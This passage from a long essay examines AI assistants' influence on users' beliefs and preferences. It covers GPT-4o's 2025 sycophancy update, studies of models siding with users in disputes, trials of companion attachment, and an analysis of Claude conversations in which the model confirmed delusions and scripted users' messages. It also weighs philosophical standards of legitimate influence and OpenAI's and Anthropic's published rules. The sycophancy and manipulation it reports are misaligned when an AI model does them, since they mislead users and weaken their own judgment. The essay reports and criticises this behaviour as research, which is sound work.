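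In its explanation, published on 2 May, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its usual pre-release tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. OpenAI's account does not cover how a few days of using the updated model affected people.

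The problem extended beyond one faulty update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested eleven models from several companies, including a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. When people asked for personal advice, the models endorsed the users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on who was at fault. The voters had blamed the poster in every case, but the models said the poster was not at fault 51% of the time.

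Reddit users can be wrong, and the researchers made the models give a bare verdict in this test, which is not how they usually talk. Still, a model that contradicts the consensus in half of such cases, always in favour of the person asking, is of little use to someone who wants to know whether she behaved badly.

Cheng and colleagues then studied how agreement affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read an AI response that either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable for half of the participants, and as unreasonable and morally unacceptable for the other half.

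People who discussed their own conflicts with the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The differences were larger in the imagined disputes. The agreeable version was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict, which may help explain the results.

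No group talked to a neutral chatbot, and no group went without one, so the gap between the two groups could come from flattery making people self-righteous, from criticism making them contrite, or from both. In the experiment on real conflicts, the researchers also chose ambiguous situations, so some participants may have been right to think they had done nothing wrong. The results show that an assistant's stance can change how people judge their own conduct, but they don't show how much talking to a commercial product would have changed people's initial judgments.

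Participants' ratings of how right they were measured a belief about their own conduct, and the questions about making amends mostly measured what they thought they should do. The closest measure of a want was whether they would use the AI again for similar questions. In both experiments, people the AI had agreed with rated this as 13% more likely. They also trusted the AI more and thought its answers were better. An assistant can therefore increase demand for itself by agreeing with its users, though some participants may have wanted to return only because they believed the advice was good.

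Participants had some reason to believe it, since the agreeable version did not seem like flattery to them. They described it as fair or objective about as often as they did the critical version. A person who mistakes flattery for an impartial assessment hasn't agreed to be flattered, unlike someone who knowingly asks a friend for support.

### Coming back for company

In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, reported a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied whether people typed or spoke to it and what kind of conversation they had. The heaviest users were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

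Hannah Rose Kirk led trials, published later in 2025, with about 3,500 participants. Her team adjusted models internally to vary how strongly they behaved as if seeking a relationship with the user. Moderate levels of this behavior appealed to participants most and produced the most attachment. Over a month, participants showed signs of continuing to want the AI's company, but the researchers found no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

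These trials come closest to testing whether an assistant can create a lasting want. Participants seemed to keep wanting to use the assistant without getting much out of it, although a month may be too short for benefits or harms to appear.

### A week of conversations with Claude

All these researchers chose what their participants would talk about, or at least which AI they would talk to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, which gave them data that outsiders rarely see, but the company was also studying its own product.

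The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might mislead her into thinking the forest is scrubland. It might pressure her, without her noticing, to place economic needs above wildlife. Or it might draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her real position. The second case is a preference shift. But the researchers use "values" to mean lasting principles, not passing preferences, so a new taste for comedies would not count.

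Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured potential, meaning whether the conversation created an opportunity for one of these things to happen. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The rating was severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or the user systematically handed her moral judgments over to Claude.

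Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

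These figures are rough. The researchers found that more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of human ratings, but that is a lenient test with only four levels. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the correct rating for all but the severe ones.

In the cases described, the false belief typically began as a user's own suspicion, for instance that relatives or government agencies were watching her. Claude seldom made it up. It emphatically confirmed the suspicion, and she built a more elaborate theory on the confirmation. In conversations about values, people asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude gave a confident verdict. Some users had Claude write every message they sent to a romantic interest, over fifty or a hundred exchanges, and tell them how many hours to wait before replying.

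Most of these users asked for what they got. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, since patients defer to doctors and children to parents. They object when deference leads people to judge or act against their own values. Their objection assumes that a person has values of her own, and Sugden questioned a similar assumption about latent preferences. A user who wants to know whether her partner is treating her badly may not have a settled view for an assistant to respect or override.

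The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,000, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some of them had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and later wrote that "it wasn't me".

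In this sample the researchers found no confirmed distortion of value judgments, the category closest to a change in what someone wants. That is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because their method could detect it only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed might, like Bob the believer, see nothing to regret.

Users' ratings partly support this. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other conversations with Claude that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential, and those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Conversations with signs of distorted value judgments or actions received ratings well below average, probably because those signs often included an expression of regret. Users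 thus rated Claude's influence more favourably when they didn't recognise it as a mistake.

Only some users rate their conversations, and someone may click thumbs up for help with a letter without considering the bad advice that came with it. The ratings also can't show what those users would have thought of a more careful answer. But companies use such ratings in training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. When Sharma and colleagues tested a model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it neither favoured nor discouraged disempowering answers overall.

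Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise was gradual and the researchers do not attribute it to the new models. Conversations about personal matters also became more common, but this doesn't fully explain the trend, because the rate of moderate and severe cases rose within those subjects too. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

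### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Assistants can also weaken false beliefs. In an experiment published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Each then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo. For most participants, the researchers instructed the model to argue against the theory by responding to the evidence they had given. With a comparison group, it discussed an unrelated topic. People's confidence in their theories fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later, though the experiment did not measure whether their wants changed. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

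Most people would object more to GPT-4o's flattery than to Costello and colleagues' conversations about conspiracy theories, even though the researchers set out to change people's minds and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the flattery. The conversations gave participants reasons that they could dispute at the time and check afterwards. Those reasons seem to account for most of the effect, since it largely disappeared in a later experiment when the researchers told the model not to use facts or evidence. Someone who gave up a theory this way can probably say which fact changed her mind, whereas most of the people who wrote with slanted suggestions did not know that anything had changed theirs.

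A conversation can be unfair, however, even if every claim in it is accurate. The model that persuaded Democrats to spend less on education could have done so using only true statements about crime and veterans. Fact-checking each statement would not have caught the problem, which was what the model left out.

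## Standards for telling legitimate from illegitimate influence (2022–2026)

An assistant can steer a user using only true statements, so accuracy alone does not make its influence legitimate. Since 2022, philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have discussed several other standards. Some depend on what the user approves or permits, and others on how the influence works, whose interests it serves or who authorised it.

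The experiments on feeds and assistants suggest three hypothetical cases for testing these standards. In the first, an assistant flatters a user by taking her side in a quarrel with her sister, and she thinks it is being fair. In the second, a social network moves hostile political posts down everyone's feed without announcing the change, much as Piccardi and colleagues did for some of their participants. In the third, an assistant answers a man's evidence for a conspiracy theory point by point until he begins to doubt the theory.

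### The user's approval

Thaler and Sunstein measured benefit by whether people were better off "as judged by themselves". The same judgment could also serve as a standard of legitimacy, under which influence is acceptable if the person affected endorses it. Whether the influence meets that standard then depends heavily on when she judges it.

Carroll and colleagues describe a woman called Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant should refuse if her earlier wishes count, and order the food if her present wishes do. In a second version, the assistant has learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. It soothes her worries, and she eats badly without guilt and is sincerely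 content, although she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the original instruction.

Requiring Alice's approval beforehand protects her from the assistant's soothing, but it also holds her to an instruction she may have good reason to drop, for instance because her doctor has given her the all-clear. Asking for her approval afterwards lets her change her mind, but it also rewards the assistant for persuading her to do so.

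An alternative standard is what Alice would think on reflection. Kanwal and Tran's version relies on the preferences she ends up with, which the assistant may have produced. They mention that designers could consult her preferences over a period of time, but if the assistant had permanently changed those preferences, she would give the same answer every day.

Reflection also requires certain conditions, usually calm, full information and plenty of time. Franklin and colleagues point out that choosing these conditions already means taking a view on which of a person's preferences should prevail. If the assistant's developer chooses them, the developer decides which of the user's preferences prevail.

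### Permission to change someone

Franklin and colleagues also consider people's preferences about how their preferences form, which they call preference-change preferences. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argued in 2011 that hidden influence interferes with autonomy because the person can't correctly explain why she has the resulting preference. On this account, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, while learning and deliberately trying to improve one's own character are fine.

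The paper distinguishes permissible preference change from manipulation but leaves the test for telling them apart to a new field, "Preference Science". It does argue that people have strong reason to want influence that isn't manipulative, is meant to serve their interests and helps them towards their own goals. This is sensible advice about what to permit, but a company could follow it without asking anyone's permission.

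A service could ask users whether it may introduce them to new subjects or dispute factual claims they make in passing. This would easily settle some cases. The man with the conspiracy theory could agree to have it challenged, and the woman who quarrelled with her sister could say whether she wanted comfort or an opinion on who was right.

But the wording of the question would affect the answer. Seriously ill patients in Halpern's study mostly kept whichever box the researchers had ticked for them, and a company that asks "May we help you grow?" will probably be told yes. A user also knows less about what she has permitted when the permission is broader.

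Permission can also justify methods that would otherwise be wrong. A smoker might ask an app to frighten her with the most lurid stories it can find, knowing that they will be unrepresentative. The app would be playing on her fears, but it seems to wrong no one, because she asked for it. Her permission covers only her, so her husband could object if the app sent him the same stories.

### Influence that respects a person's judgment

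Other standards look at how the influence works. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, Nora Ammann argues that people's values are malleable and that some changes in them are legitimate while others are not. Developers therefore have a duty to ensure that their systems neither change values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. A feed that kept serving a man the opinions he held at twenty might prevent legitimate changes without persuading him of anything.

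Ammann judges the legitimacy of a value change by how it comes about, not by what the person ends up valuing. Her provisional test is how far the person directs the process and could slow it, stop it or change its course. A man who suspects he is missing something in jazz might listen to it for several weeks until he loves it. He directs that change himself, unlike a woman who comes to love jazz because she has joined a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Someone whose recommender fills his evenings with jazz videos falls in between. He could stop watching, but he never set out to like jazz, and a feed that encourages compulsive viewing may weaken his ability to stop.

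Ammann accepts that self-direction can't fully account for what makes influence legitimate. Children get most of their first values from their parents, whose influence they can't choose or redirect, and few people think all of those values are illegitimate.

Sunstein approaches the same problem by defining manipulation. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), the first chapter of his book *Manipulation* (2025), he suggests understanding it as influence that does not respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he gives a joking example, saying that he worked on the book for fifteen years and that if readers don't find it convincing, he will be so dispirited that he doesn't know how he will cope, with two children and two dogs. All of this might be true without being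 a reason to find the book convincing.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), the next chapter, gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong: it insults people's dignity and autonomy, and it displaces their own choices about their lives, which tends to make them worse off. Because the second reason depends on how well people choose for themselves, only the first would apply to a manipulator who always chose better.

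This standard handles two of the cases well. The assistant that disputes a conspiracy theory offers reasons the man can check and answer. The flattering assistant would have favoured the woman whatever she had done, but its verdict looks like an assessment of her conduct, so she can't give it the weight it deserves.

The standard that influence must appeal to reflection is harder to apply to feeds. Moving a hostile post from third place to three-hundredth gives the reader no reason to think better of the other party, yet participants in the trial felt slightly warmer toward it, and most noticed no change in their feeds. The usual ranking gave them no reasons either. If the standard covers ranking, nearly every feed fails it, but exempting ranking would leave the standard of little use for judging feeds.

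Companies also cannot rely on disclosure to stop their influence from being manipulative. Benn and Lazar (2021) argue in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* that manipulation can be entirely open, because many weaknesses in people's reasoning persist even when people know that someone is exploiting those weaknesses. The experiments with slanted writing suggestions are consistent with this, since warning people about the slant made no measurable difference.

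Sunstein doubts that the law could enforce the whole standard, because a general right not to be manipulated might be too vague and too broad. He would begin with the most egregious practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. He regards some manipulation as a form of theft. These practices give courts a clear starting point, but addressing them would do little for the woman and her sister, because the assistant may keep her from making an apology she would otherwise have made, which is not a financial loss.

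### Choice engines

Sunstein has also proposed AI "choice engines" in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), *Brave New World* (2025) and *Liberal AI* (2026), applying an idea that Thaler and Will Tucker had written about in 2013. A choice engine gives consumers information they lack and counteracts biases that would lead them to make their future selves worse off, while leaving them free to choose.

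Suppose a shopper is about to buy a £400 fridge that uses £90 of electricity a year. Another costs £500 but uses only £50 a year. Over ten years the first costs £1,300 and the second £1,000, so a recommendation engine might put the second at the top of her list and show her the totals. She can still buy the first, perhaps because she is moving abroad next spring.

Here the engine serves a preference the shopper already has, for spending less. Sunstein stresses that consumers care about different things, and he expects personalised engines to respect those differences better than a single rule could. Such an engine seems similar to the satellite navigation device he once compared nudges to. But he would also allow engines to factor in costs to other people, and in *Brave New World* he suggests that they might require consumers to take these costs into account. An engine that did so would carry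 out public policy as well as help the shopper, and it would need the kind of authority he once claimed for legislatures. He does envisage the law authorising or requiring such engines.

He acknowledges that self-interested actors might use choice engines to exploit the biases the engines are supposed to correct, and that engines might be deceptive or manipulative. He wants legal safeguards against both.

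Brendan McCord objects even to engines that steer people honestly. In the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, he notes that such an engine steers people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and free of bias, and asks who defines that ideal chooser. The engine must treat eating at ten in the evening as either a failure of self-control or something the person enjoys, which is a value judgment. Each such judgment influences the person's later choices, from which the engine learns what they want. McCord fears that the person's wants and the engine's recommendations will eventually match, and nobody will be able to tell which came first.

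This is Sugden's complaint about latent preferences, applied to a machine that can act every day on its guesses about those preferences. McCord adds an argument from John Stuart Mill, who thought that people develop judgment only by making choices. Someone who follows an engine for ten years keeps her right to overrule it, but she may lose the ability to tell when she should. She would then be easy for a deceptive engine to mislead.

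As evidence, McCord cites a study by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high-school students using ChatGPT did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on exams they took without it. But practising mathematics differs from working out what one wants, and the same study found that a version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. The result is a reason to design engines that make people think, at least about choices that matter to them. The case for Mill's kind of exercise seems weak for choosing a fridge, since a shopper who delegates that choice may have more attention left for choosing a career.

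### Whose side the system is on

A company that earns a commission on expensive fridges has an obvious motive to make its recommendation engine favour them. A standard of loyalty would forbid this by requiring the system to serve the user rather than its owner, much as a solicitor must serve her client. Unlike approval and permission, loyalty protects people who never notice the influence, just as a solicitor who takes bribes does wrong even if her client never finds out.

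A loyal system still needs some view of what is good for the user. The imaginary staff who secretly moved documentaries up a viewer's screen were loyal to her, in that they thought documentaries would do her good and had nothing to gain. A solicitor can usually ask what a client wants, but an assistant that can change what its user wants can't assume that its own conduct hasn't influenced the answer. A strictly loyal system may therefore become paternalistic if it trusts its own view of the user's interests, or flattering if it relies on what the user believes them to be.

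People other than the user have interests too. In Imbue's *Episode 34 Seth Lazar*, Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, worries about systems that serve the user's interest and "damn everybody else". The assistant that takes a woman's side against her sister is an example. Gabriel and colleagues avoid this problem by considering four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. They consider an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, such as the developer over users or users over society.

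That is fairer, but somebody then has to decide what counts as disproportionate, and until now that has mostly been developers. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) observe that developers typically trained language models on feedback from fewer than 100 people, who followed guidelines written by a few researchers. Deciding which preferences a model should follow therefore also means deciding whose preferences count.

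Personalised models might return some of this power to users. But Kirk and colleagues warn that a model which infers someone's preferences from her conversations won't necessarily do what she would endorse on reflection, and may reinforce her biases. They think personalisation needs limits, but who should set them remains an open question.

### How a company differs from a democratic government

Sunstein defended preference-shaping by a government answerable to its citizens. They could vote it out, it owed them public reasons, and courts could protect their rights against it. A company that runs a feed has no such obligations to its users. They don't elect its managers, and it can change the ranking overnight without explaining why. In *Political Philosophy of Data and AI* (2022), Annette Zimmermann, Kate Vredenburgh and Lazar caution that the ideas of legitimacy philosophers developed for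 states with authorised officials do not always suit corporations that no electorate has authorised.

In some respects, a company also has less power over people than a government does. It can't tax or imprison anyone. A user who dislikes its service can leave immediately, whereas a citizen who dislikes a broadcasting law must wait for an election and persuade many other people. Newspapers, restaurants and bookshops constantly influence people's tastes, and hardly anyone thinks they need a public mandate for that.

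Users' freedom to leave is a check on companies, because people go elsewhere when a service is slow, ugly or full of advertisements, and the company notices. This check works less well against influence on preferences, because the influence may reduce the desire to leave. Facebook users who stayed away for four weeks wanted less money to give it up again, and people whose chatbot had agreed with them were more willing to use it again.

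Leaving also protects only the person who leaves. She loses touch with her relatives, and what they see may still make them angrier or change how they vote. Critics also can't read her neighbour's feed and complain about it in public, as they could with his newspaper, because only he sees it.

### Whether using a service is consenting to it

Companies can reply that anyone who keeps using a service has consented to its influence, which is partly right. A person who opens a video app knows that it will tempt her to watch videos, just as a diner knows that the photographs on a menu are there to make her hungry. The restaurant does her no wrong if she orders a pudding she had not planned on.

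Consent to an activity covers only the influence a person could reasonably expect from it. Someone who sits down to dinner has not agreed to let the kitchen put something in the bread to increase her appetite. Likewise, a user can't reasonably expect a ranking formula to make her feel colder towards her political opponents, or an assistant to side with her whatever she has done. Terms of service may not establish consent either. Critics of Facebook's experiment on users' emotions did not accept that users had agreed to it through the company's data policy.

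*Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, a paper forthcoming in the *American Philosophical Quarterly*, uses evidence about targeted advertising and attention to dispute the common view that users have little control over automated influence. It locates the harm instead in "value collapse", roughly a narrowing of what people care about. If that is right, consent is still a doubtful standard for legitimacy, because someone may choose every video freely without choosing to care about fewer things.

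People should also be able to withdraw consent. Closing an account doesn't undo the tastes and opinions a person acquired while using it. The same is true of reading books, so this doesn't make consent impossible. But a company should get clearer permission for lasting effects than for temporary ones, such as a wasted evening.

Benn and Lazar's objection goes further, since it would apply even if every user understood the terms. It concerns what they call automated influence, the use of AI to analyse people's data and target them in order to change their behaviour. They worry less than most critics about its effect on individuals. They doubt that targeted advertising sways people much, and they don't think a company obviously exploits someone by taking her data in exchange for a free service, because one person's data is nearly worthless. They compare it to one piece of a priceless jigsaw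 puzzle, where many copies of each piece exist. A collector who buys a full set must still spend heavily to assemble it, so he hasn't clearly cheated any one seller.

Benn and Lazar argue that by each clicking "accept" alone, users have handed companies wealth, knowledge and power that they would never have agreed to hand over as a group. The companies encourage them to think of accepting as a private choice. But a million people who each agreed to the terms of their own feed have not agreed on who should control what a country reads.

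### Power over a population

Influence that is unlikely to change any one person's mind can still have a large total effect. Suppose a network changes its ranking before an election, giving each of 10 million voters a 1 in 500 chance of switching to the same side. The change probably won't affect any given voter, but about 20,000 will switch, enough to overturn a lead of nearly 40,000 votes. Benn and Lazar call this kind of influence stochastic manipulation. They think the wrong to each voter is small, partly because an attempt that is unlikely to succeed shows her less disrespect. Their concern is that a handful of people have the power to do this.

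Suspicion alone can also do damage. Voters who believe that a feed has programmed their opponents have less reason to argue with them in good faith, even if the feed has had no effect. The companies that run the feeds are best placed to find out whether a feed has changed people's views, but they are not required to publish what they find.

Benn and Lazar conclude that because this power developed in private business, its only justification is consent, and that individual consent does little to justify it. A standard of public authorisation would require those who govern what people see to have authority from the people as a whole. But Benn and Lazar can't name anyone fit to hold that authority, and they call the result an impasse. They think giving national governments the same access to people's digital lives would be worse than leaving it with the companies, because governments already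 have so much power. They also think democratic governments are bad at regulating technology.

They may be too quick to reject governments. A legislature could require a company to explain its ranking and give independent researchers access without the state reading everyone's messages or running the feeds itself, either of which would be alarming. Those requirements would give the public some of the reasons and knowledge it now lacks, while leaving the company to decide which posts to put first.

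### The standards applied

None of these writers has judged all three cases, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from their arguments. Sunstein's critics raised four questions, and the last column lists the ones each standard leaves most open.

| Standard | Assistant that flatters | Feed with less hostility | Assistant that disputes a conspiracy theory | Questions left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
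| Endorsement | Passes while she thinks it fair; probably fails once she knows how it reached its verdict | Unclear beforehand; many users would probably approve afterwards | Probably fails beforehand; passes afterwards if it persuades him | Who decides on the change? What checks them, if the change produces the approval? |
| Permission | Fails, unless she asked for support and not a verdict | Fails if secret; passes as a setting the user chose | Passes if he asked for an assessment; doubtful if he didn't | Whose preferences count, when the change affects people who gave no permission? |
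| Process | Fails | Doubtful, but so is the ranking it replaces | Passes, if the evidence is accurate and fairly selected | Who decides what to argue for, and what authorises them? |
| Loyalty | Fails, if it keeps her coming back at her own expense | Passes, if it makes the user better off | Passes, if he is better off without the belief | Who decides what is good for the user? |
| Public authorisation | Fails as a company-wide policy, though one conversation matters little | Fails, because a private company is changing political feeling across a country | Acceptable in one conversation; doubtful as a policy for millions | Who could decide for the public, and what would check them? |

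The flattering assistant does badly on almost every standard. It passes only if the standard is approval from users who don't know what the assistant is doing. Companies measure this same kind of approval when they count thumbs-up ratings.

The endorsement and process standards give different answers about the conspiracy theory. The believer may not want the argument, and under a rule of advance approval, even an honest objection would need his permission first. Process gives the better answer, since ordinary conversation would be impossible if people had to agree in advance to hear each reason. He should still be able to change the subject. But a company that chose which beliefs its assistant disputed with a billion people would have a power that fair conduct in each conversation could not justify. If the company chose the evidence badly, the same method would also talk people out of an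 unpopular belief that was true.

Standards based on permission and standards based on process lead to different conclusions about a smoker who asks an app to frighten her. Her request seems to make the influence legitimate, because she chose the method and knows what it is. The request would be a weaker justification if the app had first persuaded her to make it.

The feed is the hardest case because a company still influences users if it leaves the ranking alone. If hiding hostile posts requires public authority, so did the ranking that promoted them, and no electorate approved either ranking. Sunstein made the same point about broadcasting licences. A standard that rules out both rankings can show that public authority is missing, but it can't help the company choose which one to use.

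The company might announce the calmer ranking and let each user switch it on. That would meet the standard of permission and probably that of loyalty. But people who enjoy hostile posts would tend to leave the setting off, and some of them write the posts that everyone else sees. The company would have to justify switching it on for them by the good of other people, and their agreement to use the service doesn't give it the authority to act on those grounds.

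## What companies and governments now permit (2022–2026)

At the end of November 2026, the most detailed rules on how AI assistants may influence people were those AI companies had written for themselves. Legislatures had also acted, mostly to restrict techniques that cause serious harm or to protect children. An assistant or feed that gradually changes an adult's tastes usually breaks none of these rules.

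### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* records that the first version, in 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Read strictly, that would have stopped ChatGPT from disputing a conspiracy theory with someone who believed it. By February 2025, OpenAI had narrowed the aim to "avoiding steering users with an agenda", according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which allows the model to object honestly.

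OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. One of its five main values is human agency, defined as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Models should also treat questions objectively by default. A user can ask for a slant, but the model must not infer that she wants one from what it thinks she would like to hear, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains. In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, someone who has told ChatGPT that he is a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. He should get both sides' arguments unless he explicitly requests a partisan view.

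OpenAI also has a rule for requests that conflict with what a user might want on reflection. The model may point out that she could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). This rule addresses much of Sugden's complaint about experts who attribute their own judgments to other people.

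In another example from Clubic, a man has asked ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. When he later wants a chocolate fondant, ChatGPT should ask him once whether he is sure, and order it if he says yes. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it should not ask. Alice, who told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, would presumably get the same treatment. OpenAI lets a user's current request override an earlier instruction once the user confirms it. That seems a sensible compromise, though being asked to confirm won't help Alice if months of soothing conversation have already taught her not to worry about her health.

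Some of OpenAI's commitments bind the company as well as its models. OpenAI (2025) promised not to let anyone use its models for large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that these "red lines" have not changed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the company will never use system messages, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, to deliberately make ChatGPT less objective, and that it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

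These promises mainly cover deliberate acts, but training on users' ratings made GPT-4o flatter people without any instruction to do so. The last promise does cover training, but OpenAI decides which time on the site counts as beneficial.

OpenAI sets the Spec on its own authority. Anyone at the company can propose changes, and a group drawn from several departments approves them. OpenAI argues that it should leave users a lot of freedom, because otherwise it would be deciding moral questions for everybody. But defaults also influence people, as they did Halpern's patients, and many users will probably never change ChatGPT's settings.

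OpenAI enforces the Spec through training and its own tests, some of which it has published. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not fully follow the new version. On the day OpenAI published that version, it also updated the model behind free ChatGPT to give shorter, less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) reports that the updated model made more factual errors than its three-week-old predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on a mental health test fell from 51.7 to 48.7.

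In OpenAI's health tests, the answers also became about 12% shorter, which may have caused the errors, so the results don't show that candour makes answers less accurate. OpenAI's announcement didn't include any comparison showing how much the flattery had decreased, so outsiders can't tell how well the update worked.

The Spec does little about changes in taste. Suppose the viewer asks ChatGPT every evening for something to watch, and it recommends good comedies and describes them accurately. If she gradually loses her liking for documentaries over the year, the model has still followed the rules. OpenAI has also removed most of its detailed guidance on style, saying that answers should fit each user's preferences, as inferred from their feedback and context. After a year of conversations, the viewer's feedback and context will partly reflect what ChatGPT has accustomed her to.

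### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published its equivalent, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that the document plays a crucial role in training Claude. They want Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It should not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. They add that Claude is probably manipulating someone if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing her, or would expect her to be upset if she found out.

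This is close to a standard based on process, and hidden instructions to slant an essay would clearly fail it. The warning sign is less useful for detecting unplanned influence. A model that has learned to agree with people may be unable to report it, and a user who mistakes its agreement for a fair assessment won't be upset.

The constitution covers flattery and dependence too. Askell and colleagues accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it, but someone who leans on Claude for emotional support should also hear that other sources of support matter. They want people to return to Claude as they would to a friend who does them good, not out of compulsion. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* argues that flattery is risky because of how it changes the user. Someone whose views a model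 constantly confirms can enter a loop in which she rarely meets the resistance another person would offer.

Askell and colleagues also reason that, because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They therefore want Claude to offer balanced perspectives and, by default, not to share its opinions on contested political issues. This answers part of Benn and Lazar's worry about power, but Anthropic still decides which issues count as contested.

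Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does, but they may not use it against their own customers, for instance by having it invent a deadline to hurry a purchase. Claude's honesty rules apply only to what it sincerely asserts itself. When a user asks for help writing a one-sided essay, Claude has to weigh the benefits and harms instead. The rules on manipulation therefore do little to protect readers who find AI-assisted writers more persuasive.

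Like the Spec, the constitution rests on the company's own authority. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the international lawyer Shany asks how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic will affect its answers to researchers investigating the company or users comparing it with competitors. Askell and colleagues partly anticipate this by telling Claude not to favour Anthropic's interests when helping people, but they also ask it to weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's conduct could cause Anthropic. Those instructions should permit a truthful comparison that sends a customer elsewhere, though users still have to trust that training made Claude follow them.

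Users can check some of what Anthropic tells Claude. Lawfare notes that Anthropic publishes its system prompts, while other laboratories keep theirs private, and that such prompts may change quickly. OpenAI has promised not to use system prompts to slant ChatGPT's answers, but outsiders can't easily verify a promise like this without access to the prompts.

### Adverts beside the answers

In February 2026 OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT with American users of its free plan and its low-cost Go plan. The adverts are labelled and appear below an answer when a sponsored product seems relevant to the conversation. OpenAI says adverts do not influence the answers and advertisers cannot see users' conversations. It also said it would not show adverts to users under 18 or beside sensitive subjects such as health and politics, and that users could switch off personalised adverts.

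Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI that month, warned in the *New York Times* that this separation might not last. People had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had nothing to sell. She argued that advertising based on this record could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent. She expected the early adverts to follow OpenAI's principles, but thought the income would give the company strong reasons to override those principles later.

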